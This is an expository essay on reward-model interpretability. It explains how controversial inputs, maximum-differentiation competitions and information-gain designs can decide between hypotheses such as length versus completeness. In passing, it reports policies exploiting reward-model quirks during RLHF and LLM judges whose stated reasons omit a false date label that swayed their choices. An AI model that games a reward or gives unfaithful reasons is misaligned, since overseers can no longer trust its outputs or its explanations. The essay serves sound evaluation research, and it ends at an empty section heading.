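# Using controversial inputs to decide between hypotheses about what a learned reward encodes

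## What it means for a learned reward to track a feature

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is. Developers train it on human preferences, then use it in place of human raters when they train chatbots and other language models. A judge has a similar role, but it is a general-purpose language model that is instructed to score responses or pick the better of two, without special training. Either one can agree with people for the wrong reasons. Good answers are often longer, tidier and more confident than bad ones, so a network that responded only to length would still agree with human raters much of the time.

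Researchers can use controversial inputs to tell such cases apart. They state rival hypotheses about what drives the score, find an input for which the hypotheses predict clearly different scores, and run the reward model on it. At least one of the predictions must be wrong. The method comes from research on image quality and from the neuroscience of vision and language, and since 2026 researchers have also used it to compare reward models. It requires hypotheses specific enough to test, and "this reward model is about length" is too vague until someone says what would count against it.

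### From preferences to scores

A learned reward is trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that a rater preferred. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process. Developers write guidelines about aims such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, crowdworkers interpret them to label the pairs, and developers then use the labels to train a network whose output is a single number that must reflect all of these aims.

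A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the labels to the number. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The difference between the two scores is the margin. A margin of 0 means even odds, a margin of 1 means a 73% chance that the rater prefers y₁, and a margin of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(margin), where the margin is the preferred response's score minus the other's.

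The formula depends only on the margin, so adding 100 to the score of every possible response to one prompt leaves every margin for that prompt unchanged. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states the general result that, for any function C(x) of the prompt alone, r(x, y) and r(x, y) + C(x) give exactly the same preference probabilities, because C(x) cancels in the subtraction. Preference data therefore cannot determine C(x), however much is collected. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had to address this because they wanted the median score across several reward models, which is meaningless if each model has its own C(x). They added a small penalty to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

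The constant makes no difference when developers put the scores to use, either. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest score, and a shared constant can't change which one that is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead trains the language model, which this literature calls the policy, to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. If π_ref is the starting model and β the weight of the penalty, the ideal policy is

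π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding C(x) multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the policy stays the same.

A raw score of 4.2 therefore means little by itself, and so does a difference in scores between answers to different prompts. A hypothesis about what a reward encodes has to be about margins between responses to the same prompt. The scale of the scores does matter, because doubling them all doubles the margins and changes the predicted probabilities.

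### Tracking is a claim about interventions

A reward model tracks a feature if its score changes when that feature of the response changes and the rest stays fixed. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, give this idea a precise form borrowed from causal inference. Take a feature that a response either has or lacks, and imagine two versions of the response, Y(1) with the feature and Y(0) without it, identical in every other way. The average effect of the feature is

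E[ r(X, Y(1)) − r(X, Y(0)) ],

the expected margin between the two versions over a population of prompts and responses. Each term is a margin within one prompt, so the arbitrary constants drop out.

An average effect of zero doesn't show that the score ignores the feature, since gains on some prompts can offset losses on others. The effect of adding a feature to responses that lack it can also differ from the effect of removing it from responses that have it, so Reber and colleagues estimate the two separately. The definition also requires everything else to stay fixed, but nobody can add a correct point to an answer without either adding words or cutting something else. Any claim that a reward tracks completeness therefore depends on which of those edits the researcher has in mind.

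People often make weaker, similar-sounding claims, most commonly that the feature correlates with the score. For example, they find that helpful answers score higher on average than unhelpful ones and conclude that the reward model responds to helpfulness. Reber and colleagues showed how this reasoning can fail by adding typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The reward model penalised typos but was presumably unaffected by a review's first letter. Comparing average scores still showed a penalty for starting with a vowel, which grew as they added more typos, while a causal estimate from rewritten reviews stayed near zero. Across several leading reward models, comparing averages also gave much larger effects for length than the causal estimate did, so they suggested that much of the reported "length bias" may be an artefact of the comparison. Pooling scores from different prompts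 can add further correlations, because the scores for each prompt include an arbitrary constant.

Another weaker claim is that the feature can be decoded from the network's activations, so a simple classifier can read it off the internal vectors. The information can be present there without the score using it properly. For example, in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of reward model from the same language models, on the same data and with the same loss. An explicit reward model computes its score with a linear layer on top of the language model's internal vector for the text. An implicit reward model has no such layer. Its score is a constant times the logarithm of how many times more probable the response has become than it was under the starting model. In the training data, the preferred responses agreed with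 a statement and the rejected ones disagreed.

Both kinds ranked every test pair correctly when the responses kept their original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 1.0 and the implicit models scored 0.019. Agreement was nonetheless easy to decode. A linear boundary computed from the training responses classified all the paraphrased pairs correctly for instruction-tuned language models, and about 97% of them for base models. The implicit score did worse than ignore this information, which would have produced an accuracy near 0.5. Training had raised the probability of particular words, and in doing so it had apparently lowered the scores of other ways to say the same thing. (Training also altered the internal vectors, so the case is a little less clean than one with frozen vectors would be.)

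A judge's written reasons can omit a feature that affects its choices. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six language models from 2024 and 2025 by attaching false labels to pairs of responses, then swapping the labels while leaving the responses unchanged. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first response 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950 than when the labels were swapped. None of its written reasons mentioned the date. For Claude 3 Haiku on creative writing, the shift was 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the date either. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had already reported the same pattern.

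A model can also mention a feature often without its choices clearly depending on it. With labels for the author's ethnicity, Qwen3-235B mentioned the label in 46% of its reasons on factual questions, but its choices shifted by only 3 points, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 100 pairs per condition. Stated reasons are therefore poor evidence for or against tracking. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal (2026) also uses interventions to test whether a judge's rankings and explanations both stay stable when irrelevant cues change but the texts don't.

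### Two hypotheses that fit the same pairs

Interventions matter because features of real responses often occur together, which statisticians call confounding. Suppose that in some collection of answers, every 50 words contain one correct point. One hypothesis is that a reward model's score equals the number of words divided by 50, and another is that it equals the number of correct points. Each of these formulas is a surrogate, a simple function that turns a hypothesis into numbers. Both surrogates predict the same scores for these answers, so comparing their predictions with the model's scores can't show which hypothesis is right.

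| First response | Second response | Margin if length drives the score | Margin if completeness drives the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, 4 points | 100 words, 2 points | +2 | +2 |
| 250 words, 5 points | 200 words, 4 points | +1 | +1 |
| 150 words, 3 points | 300 words, 6 points | −3 | −3 |

The predictions match exactly, and they would still match on a million more pairs like these. Any blend, such as 30% length and 70% completeness, would fit equally well, so we can't even determine the proportions from the data.

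Because completeness and length are confounded, the training labels don't favor learning completeness over length. Ordinary test pairs have the same confound, so a researcher who checks the network on them can't tell which feature it learned.

Real data are less regular than this, but a few exceptions don't help much in telling the two hypotheses apart. Suppose the longer answer makes more correct points in 970 of 1,000 test pairs and fewer in the other 30. The hypotheses rank the same response first in those 970 pairs, so their accuracies can differ by at most 3 percentage points, a gap that rater disagreement can easily hide. Zhao makes a similar point about a single label. If a rater prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that leaves out a critical caveat, the label doesn't show how much the rater valued caution and how much they valued brevity.

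### Equal accuracy, different rewards

This matters in practice because reward models with similar test accuracy can behave differently on other inputs. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by training reward models that differed only in their random seeds. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch, then trained each copy five times on preference data, which produced 25 reward models per size for each task. On held-out pairs of Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so they would have looked about equal on an ordinary benchmark.

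When the reward models were used to select the best of 16 responses, however, two models with different pretraining seeds selected different responses more than half the time, for both summaries and assistant dialogue, at every model size. Some of this disagreement is probably harmless, since several of the 16 may be about equally good. But reward models with other pretraining seeds also scored a model's top-ranked responses clearly lower than that model did. As RLHF moved the policy away from its starting point, the reward models agreed even less on how to rank its outputs. The training data did not determine how to score these responses, so models with different pretraining seeds learned to score them differently.

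Newer work finds similar spread with less variation in the setup. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten scoring layers on the same preference data and found that they differed in their margins as well as their raw scores, so constants added to each prompt's scores can't be the whole explanation. The layers were hardly independent models, since they shared one frozen network, but they differed even though this left them little room to do so. Part of the variation could be due to differences in scale. Christian and colleagues took ten open reward models, nine of them from the top twenty of the RewardBench leaderboard, and used each to score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed widely, even between models from the same developer. Many of those tokens are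 code fragments or whitespace, very unlike anything in the training data, so this is better evidence that the models extrapolate differently than that they would rank real answers differently.

Reward models with high benchmark scores still have this problem. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that top models agree with annotated preferences 94% of the time on RewardBench and 84% on its successor, but give different scores to equally good answers, for example when a prompt asks for any one winner at Wimbledon 2019. A policy can learn to exploit such differences. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on preferences that vary in style while correctness stays constant, and the best reached 69.97% pairwise accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF training, which seems about right.

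Agreement between reward models isn't much reassurance either. In the assistant dialogues that Eisenstein and colleagues used, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were formatted as lists. After RLHF, the share rose to roughly 50% for three of the five reward models, and also for the ensemble that combined all five. Averaging can't remove an error that the models share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this, showing that as an ensemble with a common bias grows, its policy converges to the policy for the biased average reward.

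More ordinary data won't settle what a reward model tracks, and neither will a second reward model that agrees with the first. In the worked example, comparing a padded answer of 300 words and two correct points with a terse one of 100 words and four would be more informative than a million typical pairs. The length hypothesis predicts a margin of +4 for the padded answer, while the completeness hypothesis predicts −2. This pair is easy to find because the example has only two features and a known rule linking them. A real reward model has many features and no known rule linking them, so it is harder to tell which inputs would separate the hypotheses.

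## What makes an input controversial

Researchers who study image quality faced this search problem in the 2000s. They had formulas for predicting how good a picture looks to people, but any practical set of test pictures covered only a tiny part of the possible ones. In *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, Wang and Simoncelli (2008) proposed having a computer build the pictures on which two formulas disagree most, so that people would need to judge only those.

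### Maximum differentiation

Their simplest example compares two models of contrast, which is how much a bright square stands out from a darker background. One model equates contrast with the difference in luminance between the square and the background. The other divides that difference by the background's luminance. Suppose luminance can range from 10 to 100, and the background starts at 20 and the square at 40. The difference is then 20 and the ratio is 1. The method holds one model's value fixed while making the other's as high and as low as the range allows, then swaps the models' roles.

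| What stays the same | Background, square | Difference | Difference ÷ background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 10, 30 | 20 | 2 |
| Difference | 80, 100 | 20 | 0.25 |
| Ratio | 10, 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Ratio | 50, 100 | 50 | 1 |

People then pick the square with more contrast from the top pair, and do the same for the bottom pair. If they reliably pick the same square from the top pair, that is evidence against the difference model, because it gives both squares the same contrast. If their choices for the bottom pair split about evenly, that is consistent with the ratio model.

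Real pictures have as many dimensions as pixels, so Wang and Simoncelli had to search for the extremes numerically. They compared mean squared error (MSE), which averages the squared pixel differences between a distorted picture and the original, with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness. They started with an original picture with random noise added and changed its pixels in small steps that raised SSIM as fast as possible, correcting after each step to keep MSE constant. They did the same to lower SSIM, then held SSIM constant while raising and lowering MSE.

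Five people, one of them an author, judged 200 such pairs. When the starting noise was weak, they were guessing. At medium and high noise, they could tell the best SSIM picture from the worst at equal MSE much more easily than the best MSE picture from the worst at equal SSIM, which counts against MSE. Some pictures with equal SSIM also looked plainly different, which counts against SSIM. A visible difference is evidence against a metric however the computer found the pictures. Seeing no difference is weaker evidence, because the search can get stuck before it reaches the most extreme picture.

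The method needs the gradient of both models (the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the score fastest), and it handles only two models at a time. In *Group Maximum Differentiation Competition*, Ma, Duanmu and colleagues avoided both limits by selecting images from a large pool. They ran 16 quality models on 99,624 images. Each model served in turn as the defender, and they sorted the images into six levels by its score, so the images within a level were about equally good according to that model. Each of the other 15 models then acted as an attacker, and the images it scored highest and lowest in each level formed a pair. This gave 16 × 15 × 6 = 1,440 pairs for people to compare. If people see a clear difference in quality between the two images, that counts against the defender, and if the images look equally good, that counts against the attacker.

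One of these contests was between SSIM and MS-SSIM, a version that compares images at several scales. Two images with an SSIM of 30 had MS-SSIM scores of 78 and 13, and they looked drastically different. Two images with an MS-SSIM of 30 had SSIM scores of 53 and 13 but looked about the same. MS-SSIM therefore won both as attacker and as defender. However, Ma and colleagues point out that a model that is accurate almost everywhere but fails badly on a few unusual images would be a strong attacker and a weak defender.

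### A score for disagreement

In a MAD pair, one model predicts no difference and the other predicts a large one. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) looked instead for single images that push two models towards opposite answers. They define a controversial stimulus as one that elicits clearly distinct responses from two or more models. The definition also works for text and for hypotheses, so a controversial input is one for which two or more candidate models or hypotheses predict clearly different responses.

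To search for such inputs, a researcher needs a controversiality score, a number that is high when the candidates disagree strongly. Golan and colleagues worked with image classifiers, which give each possible label a probability. Write p_A(y) for the probability that model A gives to label y. For two labels y_a and y_b, their score is

c = min{ p_A(y_a), 1 − p_A(y_b), p_B(y_b), 1 − p_B(y_a) }.

The score is high only if model A detects y_a and not y_b, while model B detects y_b and not y_a. It needs the two "not" terms because these classifiers judge each label separately, so one could detect both a 3 and a 7 in the same image. If a model's probabilities have to sum to one, the other two terms are enough.

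Take y_a to be 7 and y_b to be 3, and consider three made-up images:

| Image | A: p(7), p(3) | B: p(7), p(3) | The four terms | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.75 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.75, 0.80 | 0.788 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.45, 0.65 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.795 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.05 |

The average would rank the second image highest, even though B has little confidence in its classification. If people see a 3, A is badly wrong, but if they see a 7, B is only slightly wrong, so the image tests A much more severely than B. With the minimum, A's near-certainty can't make up for B's low confidence. The first image then ranks highest, and its score just reaches 0.75, the threshold Golan and colleagues used. The third image scores close to zero because both models classify it as a 7.

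This works only if the probabilities mean roughly the same thing in both models. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so Golan and colleagues first rescaled each model's outputs on ordinary images. They also regard the minimum as a heuristic stand-in for a quantity that is harder to compute, the expected information a response would give about which model is right.

Margins can be scored in a similar way. If candidate A predicts a margin of m_A and candidate B predicts m_B, the score min(m_A, −m_B) is large only when A clearly favours the first response and B clearly favours the second. For the padded and terse answers described earlier, the length hypothesis predicts +4 and the completeness hypothesis −2, so the score is min(4, 2) = 2. For an ordinary pair on which both predict +2, it is min(2, −2) = −2.

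*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of score. It rescales each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1 and selects the pairs with the largest difference in margin, |m_A − m_B|. By that formula, margins of +0.9 and +0.1 are further apart than margins of +0.3 and −0.3, although in the first case both models prefer the same response. Whether this matters depends on the adjudicator, meaning whatever supplies the judgment that decides between the candidates. An adjudicator that returns a number on the same scale can decide between +0.9 and +0.1, but a person who only names the better response can't.

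### Selecting inputs or building them

Selecting inputs from a pool takes little human effort because the models evaluate the whole pool and people judge only the selected items. The number of those items depends on how many candidate hypotheses there are and how many items the researcher takes for each pair of hypotheses, so the pool can grow without adding to the labelling. The inputs also stay realistic if the pool is realistic. But selection can only find disagreements that the pool already contains, and for confounded hypotheses there may be hardly any.

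Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, compared two models of the human auditory cortex, one based on a standard speech-recognition network and the other on a robust version, trained to withstand small changes designed to fool it. For natural sounds, the two models' predictions of brain activity correlated almost as highly as those of one model trained on two different sets of sounds, so brain scans couldn't show which model was better. The researchers then synthesised sounds for which the two models' predictions were uncorrelated but still varied widely. In six new listeners, the robust model predicted responses to these sounds slightly better than it had for natural ones, while the standard model's accuracy fell to nearly zero.

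Synthesis by gradient starts from an input, often random noise, and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the controversiality score. If the score is the exact minimum of the four terms, only the smallest term affects it at any moment, which makes the search awkward. Golan and colleagues therefore maximised a smooth version, in which all four terms contribute and the smallest contribute most. The search can still fail, and it must fail if the two models draw the same boundaries between the labels. When it succeeds, the result may be unlike anything people would encounter. Golan and colleagues count this as a strength, because a model with enough parameters can match human labels on familiar images for the wrong reasons, and unfamiliar images show how it generalises. Wang and Simoncelli were more cautious, noting that failure on highly unnatural images might only show that a model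 has a limited range of use. That seems the safer reading for reward models too, unless a policy in training is likely to produce similarly unnatural text.

Text adds a difficulty because words are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts. One option is to search over word substitutions. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues did this in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgements* to find sentence pairs that two language models rank in opposite orders.

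### At least one candidate is wrong

However a researcher finds the input, the inference from it is short:

1. Candidates A and B predict incompatible responses to this input, so no single response would fit both.
2. The adjudicator gives one response.
3. Therefore at least one candidate is wrong about this input.

The logic is fine, but each premise can fail in practice. In *I Am Going MAD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) give an example of premise 1 failing. They ran eleven image classifiers on 168,000 photographs and selected 1,650 on which pairs of classifiers gave very different labels. Exactly one classifier was right for 53.5% of the selected photographs, and both were wrong for 13.6%. For the remaining 32.9%, the labels differed but both were right, because a photograph can contain more than one thing, such as guacamole and the mortar that holds it.

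Numerical predictions raise a similar problem, since no surrogate fits a reward model exactly. If the length and completeness surrogates are each typically off by 3 points, an observed margin of +1 is compatible with both of their predictions for the padded answer, +4 and −2. Before looking at the result, a researcher has to decide how much error to allow. Otherwise, they could excuse a wrong prediction from either surrogate by allowing more error afterward.

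Premise 2 is doubtful when people adjudicate, because they often disagree. In the MAD experiment, viewers differed widely about some of the high-noise pictures with equal SSIM. This is less of a problem with a reward model, which gives essentially the same score every time it runs on the same text.

Even when both premises hold, they show only that at least one candidate is wrong, and both may be. Severo, Theis and Ballé (2023), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric*, held a MAD competition between a learned measure of image similarity and one that needs no training, which exposed failures in both. In the study by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, people often saw no digit in images that two classifiers had confidently labelled as different digits. Such results are still useful, but they don't show which candidate is better.

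Showing that a surrogate is wrong about one input isn't enough to show that the reward model tracks something else. Suppose a reward model gives the padded answer a margin of −1.9 over the terse one, and the length surrogate gets this wrong while the completeness surrogate is close. This doesn't establish that the model tracks completeness, because the surrogate might be a poor statement of the length hypothesis. A model that rewards length up to 150 words and penalises it after that could also prefer the 100-word answer to the 300-word one, and its score would still depend only on length. The padded answer probably repeats itself as well, so a model that penalises repetition and ignores completeness could produce the same margin. The pair is also unusual, so the model may be treating it differently from ordinary answers. To rule out these explanations, the researcher needs to test other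 pairs and other candidates. Wang and Simoncelli say that their own method can falsify a model but can't prove one correct.

### What "controversial" does not mean

Controversial inputs differ from adversarial examples, which are designed to make a model give a wrong answer. Searching for an adversarial example requires knowing or assuming the right answer. Usually, the assumption is that a change too small for people to notice can't alter the correct label. A search for controversial inputs doesn't require the right answer, because it only looks for inputs on which two models disagree. The adjudicator is needed only once, after the search, so it can be slow or expensive.

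A controversial input also works as an adversarial example for at least one of the models, because two incompatible answers can't both be right. But an adversarial example isn't always controversial, because it can fool both models in the same way. Wang and colleagues checked this on ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Two standard classifiers gave the same wrong label to 3,149 of them, so those photographs can't be used to tell the classifiers apart.

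An input can be difficult without being controversial. A subtle question of tax law may be hard for everyone, yet all the candidates may predict the same margin. Ambiguous items can also be uninformative, because if the adjudicator has no clear preference, its response provides little evidence against any candidate. Luo and colleagues allow for this case and note that such pairs contribute less to their ranking.

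An item on which one model has low confidence isn't a good test either. Wang and colleagues kept only photographs for which both classifiers gave their chosen labels a probability of at least 0.8, because a low-confidence mistake probably lies near a decision boundary and reveals little about the rule behind it. The minimum in the controversiality score has much the same effect.

A pair of texts is controversial when the hypotheses predict different reward margins between them, whatever their topic. If two hypotheses about a reward model predict the same margin between two essays on gun control, that pair is not controversial. A pair of answers about how long to boil an egg is controversial if one is long and vague, the other is short and correct, and the hypotheses are that the model rewards length and that it rewards correctness.

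### Who competes and who decides

Researchers can apply this to reward models in two ways, which answer different questions. One is to make the reward models themselves the candidates. Luo and colleagues did this with ten reward models, using a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the adjudicator in place of people. They ranked the reward models by how often each agreed with the adjudicator on contested pairs. The ranking can help someone choose a reward model, but it doesn't explain the models' choices. A model could rank first because it tracks correctness, or because it tracks some stylistic habit that the adjudicator also favors.

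The other way is to take a single reward model and use rival explanations of it, stated as surrogates, as the candidates. The reward model's scores on the pairs then decide between them. Only this arrangement directly tests what the model tracks. The surrogates predict how the reward model will score the answers, not how it should, so it doesn't matter which answer is actually better. If the reward model scores the padded answer higher, that is evidence for the length hypothesis over the completeness hypothesis.

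This second use is also closer to the original neuroscience, where the system under study was used to decide between models of it. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte asked people to judge their images because they wanted to explain human vision, and the neural networks were candidate explanations of it. Skrill and colleagues likewise used the auditory cortex to decide between models of the auditory cortex. When people judge between reward models, the experiment looks much the same, but the systems under study are now the candidates, and the experiment tests which of them agrees best with people rather than how one of them works.

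A reward model can score thousands of pairs in the time a person takes to read a few, so researchers can test explanations on many more comparisons than they could with human raters. They still need to choose the pairs carefully, because a thousand pairs that all distinguish a preference for length from a preference for completeness would not help distinguish a preference for completeness from a dislike of repetition.

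## How much a disagreement can tell

Some controversial inputs provide far more evidence than others. The amount depends on how confidently each hypothesis predicts the response, and a researcher can estimate it before running the test.

### The evidence from one response

Suppose two candidates predict which of two answers a rater will prefer. Candidate A gives the first answer a probability of 0.9, and candidate B gives it 0.1. If the rater prefers the first answer, A gave that outcome nine times the probability that B did. This likelihood ratio multiplies the odds in favor of A, so a researcher who thought A and B equally likely to be right should now think A nine times as likely as B. If the rater prefers the second answer, the ratio is 1/9 and the odds move just as far toward B.

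Ratios from independent trials multiply, so it's convenient to take logarithms and add them. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a ratio of 9 is worth 2.20 nats. The researcher can't know the response in advance but can work out the average. If A is right, and A and B give the first answer probabilities p and q, one trial yields on average

I(A, B) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

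nats in A's favour. O'Reilly's *Reference posterior distributions*, a textbook section, credits this average to a 1951 paper by Kullback and Leibler. For 0.9 and 0.1 it comes to 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats.

Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, estimate how many trials a test will need by dividing the logarithm of the target odds by this average. For odds of 20 to 1, the logarithm is ln 20, or 3.00 nats.

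| A's prediction | B's prediction | Average evidence per trial if A is right | Trials to reach 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.76 nats | about 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.83 nats | about 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.08 nats | about 36 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.02 nats | about 150 |

The gap between the predictions is eight times larger in the top row than in the bottom one, but each trial provides 87 times as much evidence. Searching for controversial inputs therefore makes statistical sense, since two comparisons on such inputs may provide as much evidence as 150 ordinary ones.

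The trial counts are averages, and individual runs vary a lot. If A is right, two trials at 0.9 and 0.1 have an 81% chance of bringing the odds to 81 to 1, but an 18% chance of leaving them unchanged. After 150 trials at 0.6 and 0.5, the odds are at least 20 to 1 only about half the time, and about one time in ten the data favour B.

### More than two candidates

With several candidates, there is no single ratio to maximise. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley adapted Claude Shannon's theory of communication to measure the information an experiment provides when the aim is to learn about the world rather than reach a decision. Statisticians now widely use his measure to design experiments, as Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) note in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*.

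Each candidate i has a probability P_i of being right. The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ P_i ln P_i, is highest when all the candidates are equally probable and zero when one is certain. Each response the adjudicator might give would lead to updated probabilities and a new entropy. The expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average of these new entropies, weighted by the probability of each response.

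For two equally probable candidates that predict 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats, a gain of 0.37. For predictions of 0.6 and 0.5, the gain is 0.005. These gains are smaller than the numbers in the table because two candidates have at most 0.69 nats of uncertainty to remove, while the log odds can grow without limit. The two measures are still closely related. *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (Ginebra, 2007) shows that any measure meeting a few minimal requirements is equivalent to a measure of how much the experiment's likelihood ratios vary.

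Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, turned this into a working procedure for researchers with several theories of the same process. After each experiment, they calculate which conditions would discriminate best between the theories and use those conditions for the next one. The exact gain involved a difficult integral, so they maximised an upper bound on it:

D = Σ P_i P_j [I(i, j) + I(j, i)], summed over all pairs of candidates.

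Meeter and colleagues thought it strange to maximise an upper bound instead of a lower one. In the 0.9 and 0.1 example, D is 0.88, which is more than the total uncertainty. They also warned that a large I can dominate the sum even when it concerns candidates that earlier data have nearly ruled out. The exact gain for a choice between two answers is a short sum, so researchers who compare reward models can usually compute it directly instead of using the bound.

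The best input also changes as evidence comes in. Suppose the three hypotheses are that a reward model rewards length, that it rewards completeness, and that it penalises repetition. One pair contrasts a long, padded answer with a terse, complete one. In the other pair, the answers are equally long, but one is complete and repetitive while the other is incomplete and varied.

| | Padded or terse | Complete and repetitive, or incomplete and varied |
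|---|---|---|
| Length: chance of preferring the answer named first | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Completeness: the same | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Repetition: the same | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Expected gain if all three are equally probable | 0.45 nats | 0.13 nats |
| Expected gain once length is down to 4% | 0.09 nats | 0.19 nats |

The padded pair produces the largest disagreement between any two hypotheses, and at first it is the better test. It becomes less useful once the length hypothesis has been nearly ruled out, because most of the disagreement is with that hypothesis, which hardly needs more testing.

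Meeter and colleagues measured how much this kind of planning reduces the number of tests needed. In one simulation, the task was to find the one coin in a set that came up heads 45% of the time instead of 50%. With three coins, choosing which coin to toss based on earlier results took 1,518 tosses on average, compared with 2,695 when the computer picked coins at random. With twelve coins, the averages were 6,060 and 24,206. The reduction grew with the number of hypotheses, one per coin, because random tosses go mostly to coins that are already unlikely to be the biased one.

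### When the largest disagreement is a poor test

A simpler rule is to choose the input on which the predictions differ most. William Hunter and Albey Reiner proposed this in 1965, using the squared difference between two models' predictions. For reward models, Luo and colleagues maximise the difference in margin, which ranks pairs in the same order as the squared difference. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, report that the rule is the best possible for two models when the noise in the responses is Gaussian. That holds if the noise is equally large for every input, which is not always the case.

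Box and Hill's criterion allows for unequal noise. Write d for the difference between two candidates' predictions, σ² for the variance of the adjudicator's responses, and s_A² and s_B² for the variances of the candidates' own predictions. As Schwaab, Silva and colleagues (2006) give it in *A new approach for sequential experimental design for model discrimination*, the contribution of one pair of candidates is proportional to

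d² [1/(σ² + s_A²) + 1/(σ² + s_B²)] + (s_A² − s_B²)² / [(σ² + s_A²)(σ² + s_B²)].

A large d means little if the variances beneath it are also large. Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti later criticized the last term because it can lead researchers to inputs where the candidates differ in precision but hardly at all in what they predict.

Noise in the adjudicator can easily reverse a ranking of pairs by disagreement. Suppose two candidates give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that raters prefer the first of two long technical answers, but raters misread such answers and report the opposite of their real preference 30% of the time. The probabilities that raters report preferring the first answer are then 0.66 and 0.34, and a trial yields 0.21 nats on average. A pair of short answers with predictions of 0.8 and 0.2 and a 2% error rate yields 0.76 nats, over three times as much, although the candidates disagree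 less about it.

Overconfident candidates cause a similar problem that is harder to spot. If two candidates predict 0.99 and 0.01, a trial appears to provide 4.5 nats of evidence. But if candidates that confident are right only 70% of the time on such inputs, the calibrated predictions are 0.7 and 0.3, and a trial provides 0.34 nats. A search for maximum disagreement tends to find inputs where the candidates are overconfident. Rescaling the outputs using ordinary data helps, but the correction may not hold for inputs unlike that data.

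Some disagreements also disappear when a candidate has adjustable parameters. Suppose the length hypothesis predicts a margin of +4 and the completeness hypothesis +2. If nobody has fixed how many points a word is worth, halving that weight brings the length prediction to +2 as well. No positive weight can turn +4 into −2, so the padded and terse answers remain a good test. In 1975, Atkinson and Fedorov used this idea in what statisticians call T-optimum designs. They assume one model is true, refit the other model's parameters for each proposed set of inputs, and choose the set on which the refitted model's predictions still differ most from the true model's.

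Adjustable parameters also make the reported odds less reliable. In another simulation, Meeter and colleagues tried to identify an exponential curve among polynomial ones, estimating all the parameters from the data. Even when they required odds of 9,999 to 1 before stopping, one version of the procedure rejected the true curve 8 times, apparently in 100 runs.

The trial counts also assume that trials are independent, but a search that scores inputs one at a time may return many rewordings of the same input. If the errors on any two of n similar pairs have correlation ρ, the n pairs provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, 1,000 pairs provide about as much as 10 independent ones. The remedy is to choose the whole set jointly. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte left this to future work, and a later study of faces attempted it.

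Golan and colleagues used a heuristic score instead of expected information gain because calculating the latter for complex vision networks would require strong assumptions. For example, they would have to assume how often people would give each possible rating if a particular network were the correct model of human vision, since the network's output doesn't determine that.

The heuristic may work almost as well as the full calculation. According to Schwaab and colleagues, extensive simulations in the 1970s found no systematic difference between experiments planned with Box and Hill's criterion and those planned with Hunter and Reiner's, so many researchers preferred Hunter and Reiner's because it was simpler. The full calculation seems most worthwhile when the uncertainty varies a lot between inputs, as it probably does when some of them are computer-generated.

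### Near-ties and disagreements

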